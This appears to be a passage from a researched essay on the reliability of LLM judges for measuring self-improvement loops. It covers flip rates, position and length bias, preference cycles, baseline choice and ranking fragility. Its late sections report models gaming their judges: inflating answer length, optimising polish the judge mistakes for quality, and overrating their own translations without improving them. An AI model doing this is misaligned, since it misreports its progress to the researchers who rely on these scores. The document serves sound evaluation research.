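Ayyagari's flip rates measure the share of pairs of runs that disagree. They are higher than the flip rate defined earlier, which is the share of verdicts that differ from the majority. If a judge picks A in seven runs and B in three, 30% of its verdicts differ from the majority, but 21 of the 45 pairs of runs (47%) disagree. By the earlier definition, Gemini's flip rate on Arena-Hard would be roughly 3%.

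Most comparisons got the same verdict on every run. Gemini's verdict changed at least once on 12.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons, and on those, two runs disagreed 39.6% of the time. The other judges had similar disagreement rates (34% to 40%) on the comparisons where their verdicts changed, and the judges differed mainly in how many comparisons got inconsistent verdicts.

Ayyagari suggests some causes but didn't test them. Cloud services process many requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which a chip adds numbers. This slightly changes the rounding, which may be enough to change a close verdict.

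The true rates may be higher, because some services store a response and return it when the same request comes again. Ayyagari did not prevent this, so stored responses may explain part of Haiku's consistency. In a separate study, 99.8% of the repeated judge calls in Anand's first attempt returned a stored response. Gemini also ran with the smallest reasoning allowance available, which could have made it either more or less stable.

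### Why stable rankings can still be uncertain

Gemini's contradictions mostly cancelled out over hundreds of prompts. The top model, top three and top five in its rankings were the same in all ten runs. Lower down, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B had win rates of 39.6% and 39.3% on AlpacaEval 2, and their usual order was reversed in four of the ten runs.

The other judges' rankings were less stable. On Arena-Hard, Sonnet 4.5's top three differed in at least 51% of pairs of runs. Haiku's top five differed in at least 36% of pairs, even though its verdicts rarely contradicted each other, because two models were almost tied for fifth place.

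A ranking can be the same on every run and still depend on which prompts the benchmark contains. To test this, Ayyagari drew 20,000 random sets of prompts from the originals, using one of the ten verdicts for each prompt. If the higher-ranked of two neighbouring models stayed ahead in fewer than 95% of these draws, the benchmark could not reliably separate them. With Gemini as judge, six of the nine neighbouring pairs on Arena-Hard and four of nine on AlpacaEval 2 fell below this threshold.

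Ayyagari then varied the prompts and the runs separately. The table shows how many of the nine neighbouring pairs Arena-Hard could not separate.

| Judge | Only prompts vary | Only runs vary | Both vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 4 | 7 |

Noise from re-running the judge was enough on its own to make three or four pairs too close to rank, but the choice of prompts had already done this to nearly all of them. A perfectly consistent judge would therefore have left almost as many ranks unresolved.

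If a model wins half of its comparisons, with no ties, the variance of a single verdict is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If two runs disagree on 4.9% of comparisons, re-run noise accounts for half that rate, or about 0.025, of the variance. The other 0.225 comes from the model doing better on some prompts than on others. With 500 prompts, the standard error of the win rate is √(0.25/500), or 2.24 percentage points. Unlimited re-runs would reduce it only to √(0.225/500), or 2.12 points.

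The number of unresolved pairs also depends on how close the models are in ability. Ten models that differ widely would be easier to rank, while the late versions of a single chain could be harder.

### How far the judges disagreed with one another

Ten models make 45 pairs. On Arena-Hard, the judges Gemini and Sonnet 4.5 ranked about eight of these pairs in opposite orders, and Gemini and Sonnet 4.6 about 13. The judges agreed more on AlpacaEval 2, where any two differed on about one to three pairs. About 13% of the Arena-Hard answers had stopped at a length limit, which could explain some of the disagreement there if judges treat unfinished answers differently.

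Ayyagari also checked 15 expected orderings, such as a company's large model beating its small one. Twelve held in all ten of Gemini's runs, but only eight held in every run of every judge that tested them. In three of the seven failures, the judges disagreed about the winner. In two, they agreed on the usual winner, but one judge reversed its verdict in some runs. In the last two, every judge consistently preferred the model expected to lose.

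This test is strict because a single contrary run makes an ordering fail. When Ayyagari counted only the majority of each judge's runs, ten of the 15 orderings held. Gemini was the only judge to rank Gemini 2.5 Pro above Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, which may reflect favouritism, though the unfinished answers could also be responsible.

Judges also used the scoring scale differently. Gemini gave a set of MT-Bench answers an average score of 9.58, while Sonnet 4.6 gave the same answers 7.64. A researcher who switched judges partway through a chain would record a jump or drop of nearly two points even if the answers stayed the same.

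### Fifty verdicts on each of 29 close pairs

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) used more difficult comparisons. It paired answers from GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o to 29 questions, including writing, coding and reasoning tasks. The answers were close in quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared each pair 50 times at a temperature of 1, the default.

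On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the most common verdict. This flip rate varied widely, averaging 2.9% on 14 of the questions and 23.6% on the other 15. On one reasoning question, GPT-4.1-mini's flip rate was 56%. The rate can exceed 50% because the judge could also declare a tie.

Some of these flips may come from the order of the answers, which Yagubyan shuffled from run to run. A judge that always picked the first answer would have a flip rate of about 50% in this test, but would never flip if the order stayed fixed. Vardasbi, Penha and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Repetition for Mitigating Position Bias in LLM-Based Ranking*, separated the effect of order from inconsistency within a fixed order by asking three judges for 12 verdicts in each order. Across five datasets, only 0.7% to 6.3% of pairs got mixed verdicts in both orders. The rest got the same verdict all 12 times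 in at least one order. The researchers suggest that a judge gives mixed verdicts when its preference for an answer conflicts with its preference for a position.

In Yagubyan's test, lowering the temperature to zero also reduced the average flip rate, from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

Repeating the comparison and taking the majority verdict can also reduce noise. Yagubyan calculated how many repeats it takes for this majority to match the majority of all 50 runs.

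| Questions | Repeats for a 90% match | Repeats for a 95% match |
|---|---|---|
| All 29 | 3 | 11 |
| 14 with flip rates below 10% | 1 | 3 |
| 15 with flip rates of 10% or more | 15 | More than 50 |

If every question had a flip rate of 13.6%, a majority vote over three repeats would be enough for a 95% match. The majority is wrong only if at least two of the three verdicts flip, which has a probability of 3e² − 2e³, or 5%, where e is the flip rate. In practice it takes 11 repeats because the noise is concentrated in the difficult questions. A question on which the judge splits 60–40 takes about 65 repeats.

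Even the majority verdict from 50 runs is uncertain for such questions, and a stable majority can still be wrong. Vardasbi and colleagues found that accuracy stopped improving after 24 repeats, 12 in each order.

Yagubyan's 13.6% average is a poor estimate for judges in general, because the sample is small (the 95% interval for each judge runs from about 8% to 20%) and both judges are small OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025. But it does show how noisy verdicts can get when two answers are almost equally good, as they may be late in a self-improvement loop.

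### What random flips do to a curve

Suppose the newer version is really better in a share p of comparisons, and random errors flip a share e of the verdicts. The newer version wins when it is better and the verdict is right, or when it is worse and the verdict flips:

measured win rate = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

measured win rate − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

The measured margin over 50% is therefore (1 − 2e) times the true margin. The table applies this factor to four shrinking gains, at roughly Gemini's flip rate and at Yagubyan's average. Each row gives the newer version's margin over 50%, in percentage points.

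| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flips | 25.0 | 12.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| 3% flipped | 23.5 | 11.3 | 4.7 | 1.9 |
| 13.6% flipped | 18.2 | 8.7 | 3.6 | 1.5 |

Constant noise shrinks every margin by the same proportion, so it can't turn steady gains into shrinking ones, but it does make small gains harder to detect. In the essay example from the first section, it took about 2,400 verdicts to detect a true win rate of 52%. With 13.6% of verdicts flipped, it would take about 4,500, because the number needed is proportional to 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the fraction flipped. A study just large enough to detect the last gain without noise would probably miss it with this much noise, and the gains might appear to have plateaued.

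Even constant noise can make steady improvement appear to slow when win rates are converted to Elo points. Suppose each round adds 100 Elo points and researchers compare every version with the first. If 13.6% of verdicts are flipped, the measured gains in the first five rounds are 72, 66, 56, 44 and 31 points. The measured win rate can never exceed 86.4%, however good the later versions are, so the Elo curve levels off at 321 points. This example exaggerates the effect if the judge contradicts itself less often when one version is much better. If researchers instead compare each version with the previous one, every round shows the same gain of 72 points.

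### When the noise grows from round to round

Judges contradict themselves more when two answers are close. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) reports that close pairs account for most of a judge's inconsistency. In Cayir and colleagues' revision loop, for example, the judge's choices were nearly random by the time the loop stopped.

The noise may therefore grow during a chain, even if progress is steady, because later improvements may be harder to see. Early revisions of an essay might correct obvious spelling mistakes, while later ones repair gaps in the argument. For the next table, we assume that the share of flipped verdicts rises from 5% to 35%.

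| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts flipped | 5% | 15% | 25% | 35% |
| Steady progress: true win rate | 62% | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Steady progress: measured win rate | 60.8% | 58.4% | 56.0% | 53.6% |
| Slowing progress: true win rate | 74% | 62% | 56% | 53% |
| Slowing progress: measured win rate | 71.6% | 58.4% | 53.0% | 50.9% |

Steady progress now looks like diminishing returns. In the other case, progress really is slowing, and the noise exaggerates the slowdown. The true margin over 50% halves each round, but the measured margin shrinks faster and ends at 0.9 points, which would take nearly 12,000 verdicts to detect.

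Repeating verdicts can partly straighten such a curve. If the judge flips 35% of its verdicts in the fourth round, a majority vote over 11 repeats reduces the share flipped to about 15%, which raises the measured win rate in the steady case from 53.6% to 58.4%.

Researchers could also estimate the flip rate, e, in each round and divide the measured margin by 1 − 2e. For the steady chain's fourth round, 3.6/0.3 recovers the true margin of 12 points. But dividing by 0.3 multiplies the sampling error by 3.3, so a margin of error of 10 points becomes 33. At a flip rate of 50%, the verdicts contain no information and no correction is possible.

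Ties have a similar effect. Suppose a judge declares a tie in a share t of comparisons, regardless of which answer is better. If each tie counts as half a win, the margin shrinks to 1 − t times its true size. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) found that judges of search results declared more ties when the two passages were closer in relevance. A rising share of ties could therefore flatten a curve even if the judge never contradicted itself.

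### Four sources of variation

A verdict can also change because researchers reword the judge's instructions, use another judge or choose different test items (the prompts that the versions answer). Repeating the same call reduces only the noise between re-runs.

| What varies | Does repeating the same call reduce it? | What does reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Re-runs | Yes | More repeats, or more test items |
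| Wording of the judge's instructions | No | Several equivalent wordings |
| Choice of judge | No | Several different judges |
| Choice of test items | No | More test items |

The underlying formula comes from generalisability theory, a method for separating sources of error in educational tests. In a simplified form that leaves out interactions between the sources, the error variance of a measured gain is

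W/n_w + J/n_j + I/n_i + R/(n_w · n_j · n_i · n_r)

W, J, I and R are the variances due to wording, judges, items and re-runs, and each n is the number of wordings, judges, items or re-runs that the researchers average over. The number of re-runs, n_r, appears only in the last term. More items also reduce that term, because each new item adds a new verdict. A later section covers how to split a budget between items and re-runs.

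*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) illustrates this with simulated scores for written requests. Reliability here is the share of variation in the scores that reflects consistent differences between the answers. A single score had a reliability of 0.74. Averaging five re-runs raised it to 0.78. With one run each, averaging over four wordings raised it to 0.84, and averaging over three judges raised it to 0.87. Because the scores are simulated, these figures do not estimate how real judges behave.

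The effect of wording on real judges seems to vary by task. Yagubyan gave both judges two equivalent sets of instructions on ten questions, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 cases. Each majority came from 20 verdicts, so re-run noise may explain some of the changes. Zhu (2026) points out in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* that consistent re-runs with a single wording cannot show whether another wording would change the results.

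*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that re-run noise and wording alone each accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance in the average rating on a safety benchmark. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8%, and another 12.4% came from wordings that affected some judges differently from others.

These figures overstate how much the choice of judge matters for a curve. A judge that is equally strict in every round lowers the whole curve without changing the gains between rounds. Those gains depend on the choice of judge only if judges differ in how they rate one version relative to another.

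Anand measured such differences for scores from 0 to 5 on MT-Bench questions. With one judge and 30 questions, two systems had to differ by 0.63 points for the test to reliably tell them apart. With 80 questions, the threshold was still 0.54, because extra questions don't remove a judge's particular preferences.

Pairwise verdicts largely solved this problem in Anand's tests. The variance due to judges' differing preferences was only about 1% to 5% of the variance between systems. But the tests used only four judges and at most 12 systems, which ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4-mini. Ayyagari's judges also gave pairwise verdicts on Arena-Hard and disagreed much more, so pairwise comparison doesn't guarantee agreement between judges.

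Testing many items can therefore give a precise answer that holds for only one judge and one wording. Messing showed this with Chatbot Arena matches, using three judges and five wordings. A 95% confidence interval from one judge and one wording should contain the average result across all the judges and wordings about 95% of the time. With 2,000 matches, it did so only 78% of the time, because the interval had narrowed around the result for that judge and wording.

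## When do judges put the rounds in the wrong order?

A ranking can place a later round below an earlier one even if the later version is better. This can happen by chance, because the judge's preferences are circular (it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A), because the judge favors whichever answer comes first, or because of a few odd verdicts.

### Reversals by luck

Suppose a judge compares each of two versions with the same baseline, using a separate set of 500 prompts for each. Version 3 has a true win rate of 50% and version 4 has one of 51%. As in the previous section, each measured win rate has a standard error of 2.24 percentage points. The two errors are independent, so the standard error of the gap between them is √2 times as large, or 3.16 points. The true gap is 0.32 standard errors, so if the errors are normally distributed, the measured win rates will put the two versions in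 the wrong order 38% of the time.

| True gap | Chance of reversal, 500 verdicts per version | Chance of reversal, 2,000 verdicts per version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 38% | 26% |
| 2 points | 26% | 10% |
| 5 points | 6% | Under 0.1% |

Getting the chance below 5% for a one-point gap would take about 13,500 verdicts per version.

Researchers can make reversals less likely by judging both versions on the same prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calls this a "free" reduction in variance, because prompts that are easy or hard for both versions no longer favour either one. Only the prompts on which the two versions get different verdicts affect the gap. Unrelated verdicts would differ on about half the prompts. If they differ on only 10%, the standard error falls to √(0.1/500), or 1.41 points, and the chance of a reversal falls to 24%.

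Two models from different developers are less alike than that. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models on tests with answer keys and found that using the same questions typically halves the variance. In the example, this would lower the chance of a reversal only to 33%. Much of the remaining noise came from models giving different answers on different attempts. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest significant difference between two typical models fell from 11 points to 8 when they answered the same problems, and to between 2 and 4 when Wang also averaged over many answers to each problem. Researchers studying a retrained model or an agent could do the same by collecting several answers to each prompt.

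The order can go wrong in more ways when more versions are ranked. If four versions are equally good and their errors are independent, all 24 possible orders are equally likely. The next table compares this plateau with slow progress, in which every round adds one point and each version gets 500 separate verdicts.

| | Four equal versions | Each round adds one point |
|---|---|---|
| The scores rise every round | 4% | 14% |
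| The last version ranks first | 25% | 49% |
| At least one pair is out of order | 96% | 86% |

A reversal among late rounds is therefore almost as likely during slow progress as on a plateau, so it is very weak evidence for either. A perfectly rising order is better evidence of progress, but a plateau would also produce one about 1 time in 24.

Testing every pair of models for significance makes false alarms more likely, because each test can produce one. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equal models and tested all six pairs at the usual 5% level. At least one pair appeared to differ in 19% of the simulations. Among six real models that answered the same 1,497 questions, five of the 15 pairs differed significantly, but only three still did after a correction for the number of tests.

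### Preferences that run in a circle

A judge can also contradict itself without any randomness. Suppose three versions of an essay differ in accuracy, clarity and concision:

| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Version 3 | Version 2 | Version 1 |
| Clarity | Version 2 | Version 1 | Version 3 |
| Concision | Version 1 | Version 3 | Version 2 |

A judge that picks whichever essay is better in two of the three respects prefers version 2 to version 1 and version 3 to version 2, but it also prefers version 1 to version 3. Collecting more verdicts from this judge would only confirm the cycle.

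Xu and colleagues looked for such contradictions in GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts on AlpacaEval, averaging over both orders of the answers. For each prompt, they checked whether the verdicts on three models fitted any single ranking. They counted full cycles and milder conflicts, such as preferring A to B and B to C but rating A and C about level. The verdicts conflicted on 3.98% of prompts when the three models clearly differed in strength and on 8.45% when they were similar. Without the near-tie category, the shares were 0.25% and 2.86%. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker judge, gave conflicting verdicts on 21% to 23% of prompts, however far apart the models were.

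More recent judges also produce cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of long answers to questions, reports cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a much higher figure of 68% for Qwen2.5-Max, but the two measures aren't comparable. The *ELSPR* figure is the share of answers that belong to any group linked by conflicting verdicts, and such groups can be large.

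A judge comparing three versions in pairs and choosing at random would also produce a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of results are cycles. A cycle among late rounds may therefore mean only that the judge can't tell them apart.

*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) found far fewer cycles than that. Four judges compared eight summaries of each of 30 documents. When they assessed coherence, between 0.8% and 4.1% of the groups of three summaries formed a cycle. But each document had 56 such groups, and a third to a half of the documents had at least one cycle. Removing the cycles by reversing as few verdicts as possible did not reliably bring the rankings closer to human ones.

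A judge with few cycles can still be inaccurate. Mistral Small had cycles in only 4.1% of groups, but its ranking of the eight systems was almost unrelated to the human ranking. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) report in *Can LLMs Rank?* that a judge can also be consistent within a run and still change its ranking in the next. They had three models rank people for housing support and emergency care. Llama's verdicts contained the fewest cycles, but Qwen's rankings changed the least between runs. On a plateau, a judge could therefore rank the rounds without cycles in every run but put them in a different order each time.

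### Progress against one baseline, decline against another

When a judge's preferences are circular, whether a round looks like progress can depend on the baseline. For example, version 2 might win 60% of its comparisons with version 1, while version 3 wins 55% against version 2 but only 48% against version 1.

| Method | Version 2 | Version 3 | What round 3 looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against version 2 | 50% (by definition) | 55% | Progress |
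| Win rate against version 1 | 60% | 48% | Decline |
| Elo points above version 1, from all three pairings | 30 | 26 | Plateau |

The last row comes from a Bradley–Terry fit, which places the versions on a single scale and so can't represent a cycle. It predicts win rates of 54%, 49% and 54% for the three pairings, each off by about six percentage points. Publishing only the fitted strengths would hide these errors, so researchers should also publish the win rates for every pairing.

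Xu and colleagues found milder disagreements of this kind in real data. GPT-4 Turbo, which was both a judge and a competitor, was level with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus. The Bradley–Terry model would therefore predict that GPT-4 Turbo also wins 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%. When the researchers ranked 20 models using each in turn as the baseline, only 20% of the models kept the same position in all 20 rankings. On average, two of these rankings agreed on 61% of positions. Matching exact positions is a demanding measure, since one model that moves up several places pushes others down.

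The models' overall win rates formed no full cycle when the judge saw each pair of answers in both orders, twice per order. When the judge gave a single verdict per prompt, with the answers in random order, the win rates did form a cycle, in which Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B.

Some baselines are also more informative than others. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) compares the ranking from each possible baseline with the ranking from all pairings, using about 870,000 verdicts on 22 models from five judges. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best baseline, a mid-ranked model, gave a different order for about 5 of the 231 pairs of models. The worst baseline, OpenAI's o3, gave a different order for about 21. o3 was the strongest model and beat every other model on about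 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts gave no information about which of the others was better.

A chain's first version may become a poor baseline for the same reason. If versions 4 and 5 both beat it on nearly every prompt, few prompts remain to separate them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that if one model wins 55% of the prompts that separate it from another, a test needs 617 such prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Getting that many takes about 1,000 prompts in total with the most informative baseline and nearly 1,400 with o3 as the baseline. A late version is the better baseline for a study of late rounds. With only three versions, researchers can compare all three pairs directly, which takes the same number of verdicts as comparing each version with an outside baseline.

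### What tournaments recover

A round-robin avoids relying on one baseline, but in Xu and colleagues' experiment it brought the ranking of 20 models only slightly closer to the human ranking. Without an adjustment for answer length, AlpacaEval's usual ranking disagreed with the human one on about 35 of the 190 pairs of models, and the round-robin ranking disagreed on about 30. With the adjustment, those numbers fell to about 17 and 13. Correcting the judge's preference for long answers therefore helped far more than adding opponents.

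The researchers also designed SWIM, a tournament that needs fewer comparisons and works somewhat like a binary search. SWIM first pairs a new model with a random opponent from those already ranked. It then estimates the new model's strength with a Bradley–Terry fit and picks the untried opponent closest to that estimate. It repeats these steps after each pairing. To join a ranking of 20 models, a new model needs five opponents instead of 20, and the resulting rankings matched human votes almost as well as those from a full round-robin. For a chain of six versions, SWIM would need nine pairings instead of 15. The reduction is small, and a full round-robin gives researchers more groups of three to check for cycles.

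### When the order of the answers decides

Suppose a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 55% of the time. If a script shows version 3 before the baseline and version 4 after it, the versions will score 55% and 45% even if all three are equally good, which looks like a steep decline.

Many judges have a stronger preference for one position than this. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) had judges from four families of open models compare answers in both orders. The winner changed with the order in 55.4% of cases. Random inconsistency alone can't explain this rate. If a judge picks answer A with probability p in either order, its two verdicts disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%.

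Averaging the two orders removes the advantage of coming first, but it also weakens real preferences. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, worked out by how much. In a simplified form of their model, the chance that a judge picks the first answer is

P(first) = 1/(1 + exp(−(γ(s₁ − s₂) + β)))

where s₁ and s₂ are the strengths of the two answers, γ is the judge's sensitivity to quality and β is its preference for the first position. Let D be the judge's chance of picking the first of two equally good answers minus its chance of picking the second. Averaging over both orders multiplies the judge's sensitivity to small differences by 1 − D².

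For example, a judge that picks the first of two equal answers 90% of the time has a D of 0.8, so it keeps 36% of its sensitivity. Suppose an unbiased judge would prefer a new version 60% of the time. The biased judge picks it 93% of the time when it comes first and 14% when it comes second, for an average of 54%. It still favours the better version, but researchers would need nearly three times as many prompts to show this as they would with an unbiased judge. With fewer prompts, chance is more likely to reverse the order.

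The formula closely matched the loss of sensitivity in 15 real judges. In the same dataset, another judge, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, picked the first answer more than 99% of the time, so its averaged verdicts contain almost no information about quality.

Liu and colleagues' method estimates each judge's position preference along with the models' strengths, and it also accounts for answer length and for judges that favour their own model family. Adding the position term alone reduced the error in predicting new verdicts by 14% to 23% on four datasets. On MT-Bench, it also swapped the top two of six models, putting GPT-4 ahead of Anthropic's claude-v1. The whole ranking then matched one based on 1,689 human votes. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because only that pair changed places.

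More verdicts don't solve the problem if the analysis ignores judges' biases. In one simulation, judges had several biases and longer answers tended to appear in the same position. With 1,000 verdicts, 95% confidence intervals from a model without bias terms contained the true win rate only 55% of the time. With 10,000 verdicts, the intervals were narrower and contained it only 36% of the time.

Rankings can still be unstable when a judge's position bias is small on average. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* found that GPT-OSS-120B, the judge with the least position bias in its scoring tests, changed its top answer on 21% to 38% of prompts when the researchers fixed the order instead of balancing it. Errors in opposite directions can cancel in the average but still change the result on individual prompts.

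### A handful of verdicts

A ranking based on tens of thousands of votes can depend on very few of them. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top model. They used an approximation to find the most influential votes, removed them and refitted the Bradley–Terry model.

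| Ranking | Who voted | Votes removed to change the top model |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 |
| Chatbot Arena | Model judge | 9 of 49,938 |
| MT-Bench | Model judge | 40 of 2,400 |
| MT-Bench | People | 92 of 3,355 |

The two decisive human votes on Chatbot Arena both favored much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th, over the same GPT-4 model. Unexpected results like these have extra influence in a Bradley–Terry fit, which adjusts the models' estimated strengths until each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If the fit gives a model a 97% chance of winning, a loss leaves it 0.97 wins short of the prediction, compared with 0.5 for a loss to an equal. In a chain, the equivalent would be the student's original essay beating the fifth revision on a few prompts.

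The test searches for the most damaging votes to remove, so it doesn't give the probability that a ranking is wrong. Removing two votes at random would almost never change the ranking. The rankings were most sensitive where the scores were close, and a margin of error would already reveal many of these cases. If version 5 beats version 4 on 252 of 500 prompts, dropping five of its wins reverses the result, but a lead of four wins was already too small to trust. The method is more useful for finding the decisive prompts, which researchers can then check for mistakes by the judge.

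### Why late rounds are a hard case

Defenders of model judges can reply that broad rankings are usually stable. Gemini's top five was the same in all ten of Ayyagari's runs. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that, with DeepSeek-V3 as judge, ranking models using an average baseline ordered only about 5% of pairs differently from ranking them using the full set of pairings. Randomly replacing a judge's verdicts rarely moves a strong model below a weak one.

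But these rankings cover models of very different ability. Xu and colleagues' 20 models had AlpacaEval win rates from 5.8% to 57.5%, an average gap of 2.7 points between neighbours. The gaps are smaller at the top of such rankings. In the AlpacaEval top ten that Awuni and colleagues examined, the median gap between neighbours was 1.09 points. The late rounds of a loop may differ by less than that, and the purpose of a plateau study is to find out whether they differ at all. Answers from late rounds also tend to be similar, since each version starts from the last, and close answers are the ones on which judges reverse their verdicts, contradict themselves and choose by position. However, the similarity makes comparisons on the same prompts more precise.

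Versions further apart are much easier to put in order. If every round adds one point and each version gets 500 separate verdicts, judges will put neighbouring versions in the wrong order 38% of the time, but will do so less than once in a thousand times for versions ten rounds apart.

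## What if the judge errs in the same direction every time?

Collecting enough verdicts averages out a judge's random errors, but not its biases. Suppose two versions are equally good, but the newer one's style leads the judge to pick it 55% of the time. With 100 verdicts, the 95% interval runs from 45% to 65%, which includes the true value of 50%. With 10,000 verdicts, it runs from 54% to 56%, so researchers would confidently report an improvement that didn't happen.

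Choosing the comparisons more cleverly doesn't help much either. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), concentrating on the most useful comparisons raised the share of truly top-ranked entries found from 0.50 to only 0.51. This focus helped more when the analysis also modelled the judge's bias.

For a curve across rounds, what matters is how the bias changes:

measured gain = true gain + bias towards the new version − bias towards the old version

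A constant bias cancels out, but a loop that follows a judge keeps whatever the judge likes, so the bias tends to grow.

Suppose a model writes four revisions per round, which on average are no better than the version they start from. They differ in quality and in polish, and the judge wrongly counts polish as quality. If quality and polish vary independently, each with a standard deviation of one point, their sum has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The highest-scoring of four revisions is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, so its average judged gain is 1.46 points, half from quality and half from polish. The table shows what happens as the model runs out of real improvements and its revisions differ less in quality.

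| | Early round | Middle round | Late round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of quality | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of polish | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Judged gain | 1.46 | 1.15 | 1.03 |
| True gain | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0 |

Judged quality keeps rising by about a point per round after true quality has stopped improving. Testing on fresh prompts would remove an advantage that came from luck, but not one that came from polish, because the judge will give polished answers higher scores on those prompts too.

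### Longer answers

Length bias is the easiest to detect because words can be counted. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model for three rounds. From the second round on, a separate scoring model chose one answer from each pair the model produced. By the third round, the answers were nearly three times as long as GPT-4's. The model's length-adjusted win rate was 12%, far below its unadjusted rate.

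The size of that gap is uncertain, because the paper also lists an adjusted win rate of 45.5% for the same method and doesn't explain the difference. The table uses the adjusted figures. GPT-4 was the judge in every column.

| | Raw win rate against GPT-4 | Length-controlled win rate | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.4% | 17.7% | 6.59 |
| Ordinary preference training | 30.4% | 29.6% | 6.50 |
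| Repeated rounds | 57.6% | 45.5% | 6.41 |
| Repeated rounds with a length penalty | 50.3% | 50.5% | 7.02 |

Repeated rounds nearly doubled the raw win rate, while the MT-Bench score slipped slightly. With the length penalty, the answers stayed about as long as GPT-4's, and the adjusted win rate rose from 29.4% to 42.1% and then 50.5% over the three rounds. But accuracy on school maths fell from 73.7% after the first round to 65.8% after the third, so even the adjusted win rate didn't measure everything that mattered.

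The adjustment estimates how often a model would win if both answers were equally long. In simplified form, researchers fit

P(new answer wins) = 1/(1 + exp(−(q + c·d)))

where d is the difference in length, c is the judge's taste for length and q is everything else. They then set d to zero. If a version wins 70% of its comparisons, q + c·d is 0.85. If length accounts for 0.60 of that, q is 0.25 and the adjusted win rate is 56%.

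*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) reports that this adjustment makes rankings harder to manipulate with long answers. It also describes later work which found that long answers win mainly because they contain more information. The adjustment can therefore remove credit for real improvements. For example, adding a missing warning to medical advice makes the answer both longer and better, so a length-controlled curve may flatten even while the advice improves.

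Newer judges don't all prefer longer answers. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three of five judges favoured padded answers, with bias scores of 0.24 to 0.44. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude leaned towards the shorter answer at −0.12. All five usually preferred the longer answer when the shorter one was incomplete. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured length bias differently and found less than 0.011 in all 21 judges on MT-Bench, but warns against assuming the same for other tasks. A small bias on ordinary answers also may not carry over to a self-improvement loop, which can go on to produce longer answers than any in the test.

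### Does a model favour its own work?

A model that judges its own writing may overrate it. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) measured this bias as the average difference between the score a model gave its own answers and their true score. Models translated sentences into English from languages such as Yoruba and Igbo, then criticised and revised their translations for ten rounds. A translation lost 1 point for each minor error and 5 for each major one, with a minimum score of −25. The loop kept a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version.

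To check the results, a graduate student scored 50 translations from Yoruba for each of three models. The table shows how far each model's scores exceeded the student's.

| Model | Before revision | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.06 | 14.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |
| Gemini | 9.62 | 17.6 |

The student's scores showed no measurable improvement, so the models had raised their own scores by roughly 2 to 8 points without improving the translations. In one case, the original sentence was about mice that no longer had diabetes, but GPT-4's translation described "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes". Two revisions mostly changed the wording around the mistake, yet GPT-4 raised its own score from −11 to a perfect 0, while the human score stayed at −11.

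Some of this growth may not be favouritism. A rule that keeps only higher-scoring revisions also keeps some that scored well by luck, and a model with weak Yoruba will miss errors in any translation, not just its own. But another test by Xu and colleagues suggests that style matters too. They had the models rephrase another system's translations in the models' own style. The rephrasing lowered the quality, but the models treated the results as improvements.

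The human scores stayed flat because biased self-feedback held the models back, not because the models had reached their limit. When a scoring program that had access to a correct translation pointed out the errors instead, all three models improved over five rounds by an automatic measure of quality.

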